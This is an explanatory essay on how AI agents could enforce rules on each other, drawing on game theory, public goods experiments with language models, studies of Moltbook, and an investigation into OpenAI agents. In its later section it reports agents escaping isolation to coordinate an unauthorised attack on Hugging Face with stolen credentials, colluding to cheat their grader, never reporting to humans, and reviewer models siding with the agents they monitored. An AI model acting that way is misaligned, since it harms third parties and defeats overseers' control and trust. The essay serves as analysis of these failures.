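Nardin and colleagues expect a Detector to miss much of what happens, because a large system has too many participants and actions to watch, the Detector may not be able to tell who performed an action, and some communications are confidential.

The first problem is partly due to chance. Suppose Warden can inspect only a third of all requests, chosen at random. In a minute, it will see about 20 requests from an agent that sends the permitted 60 and about 30 from one that sends 90, but both numbers vary. If Warden flags every agent from which it sees 26 or more requests in a minute, it will catch the agent sending 90 in about 84% of minutes. It will also wrongly flag an agent at exactly the limit in about 7% of minutes, or roughly four times an hour.

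Warden can avoid most of these errors by waiting. Over ten minutes, it should see the offender about 300 times and the other agent about 200 times, and chance will very rarely erase that difference. But averaging over ten minutes hides short bursts. An agent that sends 140 requests in one minute and 50 in each of the next nine averages 59 a minute. Warden could send a warning after one suspicious minute and cut the limit only after ten.

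Enforcers can also pool what they have seen. In Gavel, one agent's rating of another is

R = W × E + (1 − W) × I,

where E is the share of good experiences it has had with the other agent, I is the average rating it has heard from others, and W is the weight it gives to its own experience. An agent counts as a free-rider if R is below 0.6. Suppose that Warden saw Scout keep to the limit in eight of ten minutes, so E is 0.8, but other agents rate Scout at 0.3. With W = 0.7, Scout's rating is 0.65 and Warden leaves it alone. With W = 0.5, the rating falls to 0.55 and Warden may sanction it. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how far Warden trusts reports it can't check.

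Reports from other agents can help an enforcer set a penalty. Nardin and colleagues report that enforcers who could see only part of their environment failed to stop violations by adjusting penalties to the offence, because they lacked information. Mahmoud and colleagues responded by adding reputation, so that an enforcer could base the penalty on more than it had seen itself. But Scout's rivals might lie, unlike the agents in Gavel. Nardin and colleagues mention some defences, such as giving less weight to reports from agents that have proved unreliable and rewarding agents that share information. Those rewards could also encourage agents to invent reports unless somebody checks them.

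The second problem, working out who did what, calls for a rule as well as better data. If three accounts each send 50 requests a minute, Warden can see all 150 and still not know whether anybody has broken the limit of 60. The service has to decide whether the limit applies to an account, a signing key or a developer. A rule that settles this is a *constitutive norm*, which defines what counts as what, while a *regulative norm* restricts behaviour. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) credits the distinction to Boella and van der Torre. If all requests signed with one developer's key count as one agent's, Scout's developer can't get around the limit by opening more accounts under that key. However, a developer with a thousand honest customers would then have only 60 requests a minute for all of them.

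Confidentiality is harder to deal with. The service could publish every agent's count each minute, so the other nineteen could check Warden's work instead of relying on rumours. But those counts would also reveal when each agent's user was shopping and how urgently, which a seller could use to hold out for a higher price.

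## Who bears the cost of enforcement among agents?

An agent that detects a violation may still be unwilling to punish it. The enforcer spends time or money or loses a trading partner, and the offender may retaliate. Every agent that relies on the rule benefits from the punishment, even if it did nothing, so each would prefer that another agent punish the offender. Obeying a norm while leaving others to punish violators is called *second-order free-riding*.

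### A game with four players

Economists usually study this problem with a public goods game. Suppose four shopping agents keep a shared store of prices. In each round, an agent has 20 points to divide between its own searches and filling the store. Each point put into the store returns 0.4 points to each of the four agents, so the group receives 1.6 points in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4.

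If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 points. If one agent contributes nothing, it keeps its 20 points and collects another 0.4 × 60 = 24, for a total of 44, while the other three earn 24 each. Whatever the others do, an agent gains 12 points by keeping its 20. If all of them reason this way, each ends up with 20.

If the agents can now punish one another, and each point an agent spends removes three from its target, it takes four points to remove the defector's gain of 12. If one contributor spends all four, it finishes with 20 points, behind the other two contributors (24) and the defector (32). If the three contributors split the four points equally, each spends about 1.3, but any one of them would finish with more points by leaving the punishment to the other two.

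Punishing can still be worthwhile if the same agents play again. If the defector reforms, each contributor's earnings rise from 24 to 32 points in the next round, so a lone punisher gains eight points after spending four. Contributors that did not punish gain the same eight points and spend nothing, so all three may wait for another to do it. If the agents never meet again, the punisher gets nothing back, because only the defector's future partners benefit.

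If everybody believed the threat, nobody would defect and nobody would have to carry it out. But a potential defector can work out the contributors' incentives as well as they can, and may conclude that none of them will carry out the threat.

### Punishing those who don't punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that a group could also punish members who let a violation go unpunished. He called this a *metanorm*, a norm about enforcing another norm, and tested it in a computer simulation. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his model and got a much less encouraging result.

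The model has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. An agent with an opportunity to defect does so if its boldness is higher than the probability that any given agent will see it. It gains 3 points by defecting, and every other agent loses 1. A witness punishes with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Punishing takes 2 points from the witness and 9 from the defector. After four rounds, the agents with the highest scores leave two copies in the next generation and those with the lowest leave none. Small random mutations keep some variety in the population.

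Without a metanorm, vengeful agents lose points each time they punish a defector, so they fall behind the rest. Vengefulness dies out, boldness spreads, and the norm almost always collapses. With the metanorm, an agent that sees a witness fail to punish a defector can punish the witness, with the same losses for punisher and punished. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm took hold every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

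Enforcement collapses because at first it deters all but the least visible defections. A defector gains 3 points and each of the other 19 agents loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. If every agent is fully vengeful and each of the others sees the defection with probability s, punishment takes an average of 171s points from the defector and 2s from each of the others, so the defector's lead shrinks by 169s. Defecting therefore helps only if s is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. The few remaining defections are rarely seen, and so is a witness's failure to punish them. If each of the other 18 agents has a 0.5% chance of noticing that failure, the witness loses an average of 18 × 0.005 × 9 = 0.81 points by not punishing, compared with 2 points by punishing. Lenient agents therefore score higher and spread, and boldness returns once there are enough of them.

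This leads to the odd prediction that a larger reward for defecting can help the norm survive, which Galan and Izquierdo confirmed by simulation. When they raised the reward from 3 points to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because frequent violations gave agents more chances to catch the lenient ones. When they instead reduced both the penalty for leniency and the points agents lost by imposing it to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the smaller penalty more realistic, since people who grumble at a latecomer seldom grumble as much at colleagues who kept quiet.

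Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supports Axelrod's results but disputes his assumption that an agent's readiness to punish defectors must be tied to its readiness to punish lenient witnesses. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without that link. This disagreement makes it hard to rely on metanorms alone, especially as Galan and Izquierdo could also reverse the outcome by changing how the model picks which agents reproduce.

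Software has an advantage here because a log can make a failure to punish as visible as the original violation. In Yan and colleagues' example, the rule that removes a negligent enforcer is a kind of metanorm, and if ordinary code does the removing, no other agent has to enforce it. But the platform then bears the cost of building and running that code.

### Refusing to cooperate

Agents can also punish a defector by refusing to cooperate, and they may lose nothing by doing so. In the four-player game, a contributor that responds to the defector by keeping its own points earns 36 instead of 24, as long as the other two still contribute. However, each of the other three agents then loses eight points, including the two that did nothing wrong.

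Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation this way even if its members keep changing partners and know only what has happened to themselves. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, sets out the argument for a population that meets in random, anonymous pairs. Two agents that cooperate get 1 each, and two that defect get 0. If only one defects, it gets 1 + g and its victim loses l. Every agent follows the same strategy:

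1. It cooperates in the first round.
2. It continues to cooperate as long as both sides have cooperated in all its matches.
3. After any other outcome, it defects in every later match.

One act of cheating then spreads defection from agent to agent. The number of defectors nearly doubles each round at first, so almost every agent would be defecting after six or seven rounds in a group of twenty, and after about 25 in a population of a million. The original cheater soon meets only defectors, so agents that care enough about later rounds are better off not cheating.

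Agents still have a reason not to punish, though a different one. An agent cheated by its partner in the first round knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating. If it keeps cooperating, it slows the collapse and prolongs its own gains. Kandori's solution works when l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is large enough to deter agents from cooperating with anyone who might defect. Pei points out that this loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows, and that a single defection eventually destroys all cooperation.

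In 1994, the economist Glenn Ellison fixed the argument by making the punishment milder. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all go back to cooperating. The community sets the chance of this amnesty so that an agent is just indifferent between cooperating and starting a collapse. Once a collapse has begun, one more defector affects its spread less, so an agent that has been cheated now prefers to defect. The amnesty also makes the damage from an occasional mistake temporary.

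Agents that always cheat are a more serious problem. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes a result that Wolitzky proved with Takuo Sugaya. If each member of an anonymous population has some small, fixed probability of being a permanent defector, and the population is large enough, average payoffs are close to those of universal defection, however patient everyone else is. When there are already many permanent defectors, one more hardly changes how the population behaves, so an ordinary agent loses little by defecting too.

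Letting agents recognise one another helps when the same pairs meet often, because each agent can then stop cooperating with whoever cheated it. This doesn't deter cheating enough when agents seldom meet the same partner twice. An agent learns what only one partner did at each meeting, so keeping track of a thousand agents takes on the order of a thousand meetings, and by then the punishment comes too late to be a deterrent.

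The web probably resembles this unfavourable case, since it has many agents, brief encounters and some software that will misbehave whatever the others do. Wolitzky finds that cooperation becomes possible again, under fairly mild conditions, if partners can gossip about everyone else's standing before they deal. Kandori similarly found that communities can do much better when members carry a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that reflects their conduct. Both remedies require agents to keep the same identity over time, so they would be undermined if new accounts were easy to create.

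### Paying an enforcer

The four agents could instead pay for enforcement in advance. If each gives one point of its earnings to a fund, the fund has the four points needed to punish a defector. When all contribute, everyone earns 31 points instead of 32, or 32 if the fund returns unspent points. But an agent would rather keep its point and let the other three finance the fund. The agents must therefore use the fund to punish those that don't pay, or somebody must make payment a condition of entry. A platform is well placed to set that condition because it controls access.

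Enforcers also need a reason to punish. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model in *Sustaining Cooperation*, specialised enforcers have one because they benefit from other people's cooperation, and everyone stops cooperating if an enforcer fails to punish. When enforcers' punishments are effective enough, it is best for them to punish an offender once, as harshly as possible, and for everyone then to resume cooperating.

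Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a boycott by the whole community can weaken this threat, because it also reduces what the enforcer stands to gain. Suppose that cooperation is worth 1 point a round to the enforcer, and that it values each round 90% as much as the one before. Its future benefits are then worth 9 points, so it will give up 4 points to punish a violation if that preserves them. If the others also stopped cooperating for ten rounds after each violation, the enforcer's future benefits would be worth only about 3.1 points, and it would no longer give up 4 to preserve them.

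If enforcers' punishments are weak, Acemoglu and Wolitzky recommend combining them with other measures, such as ostracising the offender. Their main arrangement is also less fragile than Kandori's, because one producer's mistake leads to a single punishment, and cooperation collapses only if an enforcer then makes a mistake too.

The threat against the enforcer is still drastic, because carrying it out would hurt everyone. A platform can motivate an enforcer agent more simply by paying its developer and stopping the payments if the agent neglects its work. The other agents then bear no enforcement costs beyond what the platform charges them, but this works only if the platform wants the rule enforced.

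### Punishing for a reputation

An agent might also punish to win the trust of others. The lone punisher in the four-player game loses four points, but it gains overall if the agents that watched later bring it business worth more than four points. For that to happen, they must recognise it when they meet it again and have a reason to prefer it as a partner. Among people, taking the trouble to punish someone else's wrongdoing may be decent evidence of good character. It is weaker evidence about software, because a developer could build an agent that punishes conspicuously and cheats when nobody is watching.

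Punishing can also damage the punisher's reputation. On eBay, a bad rating punishes a seller by warning future customers, but sellers used to be able to rate buyers in return. Wolitzky cites a study by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels of transactions in 2006 and 2007, which found that sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, particularly when both ratings were negative. A cheated buyer so had good reason not to complain. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers in this way, which made honest complaints less risky.

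### What people do

People punish more than they would if they only maximized their own payoffs. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) ran a public goods experiment with the same payoffs as the four-player game. Participants played six rounds without punishment and six with it. They knew they would never meet the same person twice, so a punisher couldn't profit if a defector later contributed more. Contributions declined when punishment was impossible and rose to a high level when it was allowed, because many participants paid to punish strangers.

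Fehr and Gächter attribute this punishment to negative emotions towards free-riders, and *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* likewise describes the punishers as motivated by anger. This result therefore gives little reason to expect software agents to punish. An agent that cared only about its own points would never have spent one on punishment in these conditions, though a developer could instruct an agent to punish anyway, or a language model might imitate human indignation.

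Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published an experiment in *Science* in 2006 with 84 participants in seven groups of twelve. Participants could join a community whose members could punish and reward one another or a community without sanctions. Most disliked the idea of sanctions at first, but eventually the whole population moved to the community that had them and cooperated strongly. When seven laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants, five met all the criteria for a successful replication.

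Part of this could carry over to AI agents. A developer that compares earnings might also send its agents to the platform with sanctions, even if it felt nothing about free-riders. Once nearly everyone contributes, enforcers have hardly anybody left to punish, so their burden becomes small. But somebody had to punish the free-riders before the community became attractive, and those early punishers may have had the same emotional motives as the punishers in Fehr and Gächter's experiments.

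Expulsion by vote depends less on anger because it can leave the remaining members' earnings unchanged. If the three contributors in the four-player game expel the defector, they still earn 24 points a round, while the defector's earnings fall from 44 to 20. But if they expel an agent that contributes 10 points, each remaining member loses four points a round. Expelling a defector also gives up the eight points a round that each remaining member would gain if the defector began contributing in full.

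In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let groups expel members by vote. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what participants had, and the groups wasted much less of their potential earnings than groups without the vote. In the working-paper version, they also report that participants expelled only the lowest contributors, and that contributions fell sharply in the last period, when expulsion was no longer possible.

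The fall in contributions suggests that many participants had contributed out of calculation, which makes this the human result most likely to apply to software. It also shows that the result would fail for an agent with a single task, which is always in its last period unless its developer or user has future access to lose. Timing matters even for participants who stay. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote to expel others only after the fifth of 15 rounds. Adding a vote on punishment after round 10 raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

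All this assumes that punishers target the right people. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* reports that students in cities such as Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate. It also reports substantial punishment of generous players in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens.

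In some groups, members punished contributors so heavily that it cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of contributors in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. They conclude that punishment helps only where strong norms of cooperation support it.

Revenge may explain some of this, and software need not have that motive. But an agent could also punish a rival to stay ahead of it. In the four-player game, a defector with 44 points could give up four of them to cut a contributor from 24 points to 12. This would lower the defector's own score but widen its lead from 20 points to 28. Two developers competing for the same customers may well care about who is ahead, and the power to punish would then let each harm the other's agents for following the rules.

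## Do AI agents enforce norms on each other in practice?

AI agents built on language models punish each other less than people do, even in experiments that make punishment easy. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, they sometimes criticise one another, but researchers haven't shown that the criticism changes any agent's behaviour. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a hacking attack in July 2026, hardly any objected, and none reported the others.

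Software agents can learn to punish. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous, but the poison took effect too late for them to connect it easily with the berry. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when other agents punished them for eating it, and better still when eating a harmless berry was also taboo, because the extra rule gave them more practice at enforcement. But the environment rewarded agents for punishing violators, so they never faced the problem of who will punish when doing so leaves the punisher worse off.

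### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people, between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round:

1. Each agent chose one of the two groups.
2. It divided 20 tokens between itself and its group's pot. The experiment multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members.
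3. Members of the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. One token either added one to another member's earnings or removed three.

Agents could see what everyone had done in the last five rounds, but their names changed every round, so none could build a reputation. They couldn't communicate with each other, and their prompt didn't specify a goal.

The researchers tested four ordinary language models and three "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one of the reasoning models, o3-mini, at three levels of effort. The last five rows of the table are the reasoning models:

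| Player | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
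| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. Agents running on o1-mini put in five tokens or fewer in 69% of cases, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. One explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents running on Llama talked more about raising the project's earnings and influencing the others. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's rules and rewrote the prompt as a story, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still defected.

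The researchers conclude that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating. However, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, so it could be due to chance. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, and something else about their training may have made them less cooperative. The experiment ran between January and March 2025, and current models may behave differently.

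Llama contributed as much as people did and, like them, nearly always chose the group with sanctions, but it rarely used punishment. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that all the models strongly preferred rewards, but the preference was weak for o3-mini at high effort, which gave 0.88 punishments per reward.

The agents' earnings allow a rough estimate of how much they punished each other, which the ratio doesn't show. If agents contribute an average of c tokens and nobody punishes, they earn an average of 40 + 0.6c. (This assumes that agents outside the group with sanctions also receive the extra 20 tokens, as the reported earnings imply.) Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. GPT-4o's agents would have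 earned 48.2 tokens without punishment and actually earned 48.1, so they can hardly have punished at all. Llama's agents fell 4.4 tokens short, which corresponds to about one token of punishment per agent per round. At high effort, o3-mini's agents fell 10.6 tokens short and would have earned more if none of them had contributed or punished.

GPT-4o's restraint is hard to interpret because its groups had no free-riders to punish. None of the four ordinary models ever contributed five tokens or fewer. A fairer test would put a few programmed free-riders among the Llama or GPT-4o agents and see whether any agent paid to punish them. The o1-mini agents, which included the most free-riders, mostly chose the group without sanctions.

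GPT-4o mini was the exception. Its agents never free-rode by this definition, but they earned 7.5 tokens less than their contributions should have brought, which corresponds to nearly two tokens of punishment per agent per round. They may have punished members who gave eight or ten tokens when others gave 15. They may also have punished the wrong agents.

### Later experiments

Punishing the wrong agents seems to be a problem. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the experiment in which punishment slightly lowered contributions, also reports that agents punished higher contributors more. People in some places do this too, possibly in part out of revenge, but revenge doesn't explain the agents' behaviour. An agent that received a lot of punishment in one round was no more likely to punish in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. The models with the strongest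 tendency to punish contributors already showed it in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

If agents penalize contributors, they discourage contributing, so it isn't surprising that contributions didn't rise. It also means an operator can't get language models to enforce norms simply by giving them the power to punish.

Punishment worked in at least one run of a five-round public goods game in *Bias Cascade* (2026), which tests whether simulations with language models reproduce known effects from human experiments. Without punishment, the agents contributed 46% of their tokens in the first round and nothing in the last. With punishment, they began at 49%, rose to 56% in the second round and stayed there. They punished at the beginning and then no longer needed to, as deterrence theory predicts. However, the paper presents this run as a positive example, and one selected run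 can't show how often punishment works.

The games above give agents a built-in option to punish. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents wrote their own rules, deliberating about a constitution for their group in 30 runs, ten in each of three simulated environments. They often proposed penalties, but always for the simulation or an "Overseer" to administer. They never proposed that an agent give up some of its own wealth to reduce another's, even though one of the environments was a public goods game that let agents spend one token to remove three. An evolutionary search for good rules, by contrast, produced a rule for punishment by peers.

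The agents' proposals could be read as another sign that language models are reluctant to punish. The proposals may also have been sensible, because a central authority spares agents the burden of punishing and keeps that power from their rivals. Human institutions mostly work this way too, and the models were trained on a great deal of text about them.

All of these experiments leave out much of what would matter on a real platform. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) concedes that the public goods game is highly simplified and that its results may not carry over to real situations. For example, every player can see exactly what the others contributed, whereas enforcers on a real platform often miss violations.

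### Warnings on Moltbook

Moltbook is a less artificial setting, since agents there read, answer and vote on each other's posts without a researcher setting the task. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents to find out how often agents told each other to do things and whether other agents objected. Such instructions can be risky because an agent may carry out what it reads.

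Manik and Wang counted a post as an instruction if it contained any item from a list of words and phrases such as "run", "must" and "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. They also sorted the comments by keyword. Comments containing "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" counted as norm enforcement, and those containing "good idea" counted as endorsement. Most comments matched neither and were labeled "other". Endorsements were more common than warnings, but warnings made up a larger share of the comments on instructions than of those on other posts. Manik and Wang conclude that agents selectively regulate one another.

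The keywords alone can't support that conclusion. If one agent writes "You must read a plug-in's code before you install it" and another replies "Yes, unread plug-ins are unsafe," the method would count the post as an instruction and the reply as norm enforcement, although the two agents agree. Posts about security probably attract many such exchanges. These posts contain more commands than the average post, and their readers use words like "risky" more often, so they could produce the difference even if no agent ever challenged another.

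The list of instruction words also raises doubts. Manik and Wang say it includes "do" and "use", so it is surprising that more than four-fifths of posts contained none of the listed words. In their abstract, they call the difference between the two kinds of post significant, but they describe no significance test in the results.

Even if every warning was a real objection, few instructions can have received one. The dataset contains 7,173 instructions but only 5,712 comments, and most of those comments weren't warnings and many were about other posts. The dataset may have missed some comments, since it consists of periodic snapshots.

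Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent followed an instruction, so they can't tell whether a warning stopped one from doing so. The objections also may not have been the agents' own, because an owner can tell an agent what to post. The operator of the agent that Wikipedia banned may have done this when the agent complained on Moltbook.

### What agents do after they post

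Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected a much larger dataset from Moltbook, with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days in early 2026. They found little that resembled conversation:

- 91.4% of agents that wrote posts never returned to their own threads.
- In 85.6% of conversations, no reply ever received a reply.
- Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on platforms for people.
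- 64.6% of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they answered.

Given these figures, warnings probably don't reform many authors, because an author that never returns to its thread won't read them there. A warning could still help other agents that read the thread before acting on the post. This may be the more useful effect, since an agent promoting a bad plug-in would probably ignore a warning anyway, but neither study of Moltbook measured it.

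Agents on Moltbook can also penalise a comment by downvoting it, but they almost never do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments, or 0.016%, had a downvote. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of all votes. Downvoting takes an agent almost no effort, so the effort of punishing can't explain why agents rarely do it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues favour the explanation that agents follow their instruction files. An OpenClaw agent that joins Moltbook adds a recurring task to its list. About every 30 minutes, it fetches a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follows it, checking its feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. Another file sets rules, such as limits on how often an agent may post. The instructions encourage agents to take part and to "be the friend who shows up".

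Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of these files to identify six changes during the 40 days and compared the agents' behaviour before and after them. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic had no visible effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. After a redesign of heartbeat.md on 1 March, the number of posts per day halved.

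The effect of a content filter is little evidence of how the agents behave, because the filter can block a post regardless of what they try to do. The upvoting advice is better evidence. The agents had access to it all along but acted on it only once it moved to their routine checklist. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead on a platform this new, where much else was changing too, but it is hard to think of another reason why the agents would start following the advice when they did.

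If this explanation is right, agents may disapprove of a post and still not downvote it, because they have no step for objecting. Moltbook could presumably get far more downvotes by adding one, but the agents would then be enforcing Moltbook's rules on its instructions, rather than regulating each other spontaneously as Manik and Wang describe. Adding the step also wouldn't guarantee good judgement. Agents on Moltbook have posted passwords and keys that give access to online accounts, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report that this material stayed up because nothing on the platform filtered it out.

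The best evidence of spontaneous objections comes from a flood of spam. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied about a million posts that 148,000 agents made in Moltbook's first month. More than half of the posts belonged to mbc-20, a scheme in which agents created and traded tokens by posting short pieces of code. On 9 February, the scheme accounted for 96% of posts. Some mbc-20 posts appeared in communities unrelated to tokens.

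Feng and colleagues looked at 160 such communities and found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in ordinary language. About a third of these, 305, were complaints. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Agents complained in 21 of the 30 communities that had received the spam and discussed it, and in 30 of the 60 that had discussed it without receiving any. Feng and colleagues take the complaints in communities without spam as a sign that agents enforce norms across communities.

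These complaints are more convincing than the keyword matches because the agents were clearly talking about conduct they considered out of place. They show that agents can act as what Nardin and colleagues call a Detector. But the complaints didn't penalize the spammers, and Feng and colleagues don't report that any spammer stopped because of them. There were also only 305 complaints, compared with almost 600,000 posts from the scheme.

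### Objections during an attack

OpenAI's agents had a much stronger reason to object to one another in July 2026, when about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

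Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined anyway, though some only briefly. One admitted that the attack was out of scope, but instead of objecting to the other agents' participation, it used it as an excuse to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it".

Wijk and colleagues found one agent that declined to take part at all after noticing that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face. Its published reasoning includes nothing about trying to stop the other agent. A second agent had obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials.

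In one case, an agent did restrain another. The agents had gained access to someone's e-mail credentials, and one of them considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, so it asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it because it amounted to social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). The first agent accepted the veto and sent nothing.

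The veto worked without any penalty, apparently because the first agent already had doubts and had agreed in advance to accept the answer. An agent that didn't ask wouldn't have received a veto in time. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that issued the veto probably took part in the attack itself, and its handle, 38148C, matches that of the agent that found the first working Hugging Face credentials.

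No agent reported the others to a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found three to six agents that considered it. One decided that it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. Another considered notifying someone but noted that it had no user to tell. None of them looked for another way to report. Some instead raised their concerns on the message board, treating it as a proper authority even though most of its active members were involved in the attack.

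### The norms that the agents did enforce

The same agents took their own group's rules fairly seriously. Most had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were working together on ways to cheat the program they thought would grade them. They developed signals such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. One agent continued to respect a hold even though, according to its reasoning, many others were violating it. Another found that somebody had overwritten its files during a hold, so it set out to restore them and post a veto.

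Agents also pressed each other to keep promises. Some of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had little left to lose and that the result would "save hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but decided that "continuity and fairness says go". Wijk and colleagues aren't certain that it ran the experiment.

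This is much closer to norm enforcement than anything researchers have found on Moltbook. An agent was backing out of a commitment, a peer criticized it for doing so, and the criticism apparently changed its decision. In this case, the norm served a project that OpenAI would have wanted to stop.

Some agents also began to sign their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. Other agents checked at least some of the signatures, although one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

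Theory predicts that agents will free-ride, leaving burdensome work for the group to others. Wijk and colleagues looked for free-riding and didn't notice any. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and several risked their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Perhaps they cooperated because nearly all of them were copies of two models with the same aim. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. One OpenAI researcher also said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Shopping agents from competing developers would have less reason to make sacrifices for one another.

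The attack is a poor guide to how often agents object in general, because these agents had impossible tasks, no user to consult and no obvious way to report a problem. Wijk and colleagues also studied agents that had used the board or shown other signs of involvement, so their main set of transcripts would miss any of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents that avoided the board from the start. Still, it is striking that almost none of the agents that knew what was happening resisted, and a few missed objections would do little to change that.

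The investigation tested whether one agent can monitor another. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that these reviewers often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch a reviewer lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

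## How should enforcement by agents be designed?

Any agent that polices others will sometimes accuse an innocent one, so its designer has to decide how many false accusations to accept. Suppose the price service that runs the enforcer agent Warden now has 10,000 shopping agents as customers and prohibits them from reselling its prices. This rule is harder to check than a request limit, because Warden has to guess from an agent's searches what happens to the results. If the rates are the same as for the shop that screened its visitors for bots, 2% of the agents resell prices, and Warden catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would then flag 190 violators and 98 innocent agents, so about a third of the flagged agents would again be innocent.

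The service could have a second enforcer check every agent that Warden flags. If the second enforcer has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it also flags about 180 of the 190 violators and one of the 98 innocent agents. More than 99% of the agents that both enforcers flag are guilty, but the share of violators caught falls from 95% to about 90%.

The second check is worthwhile when the sanction is exclusion. Deterrence depends on the gap between a violator's chance of exclusion and an innocent agent's. The second check narrows that gap only from 94 percentage points to 90, and it makes innocent agents about a hundred times less likely to lose access. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken exclusion, so a second check before every warning may not be worthwhile.

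### Checks that make the same mistakes

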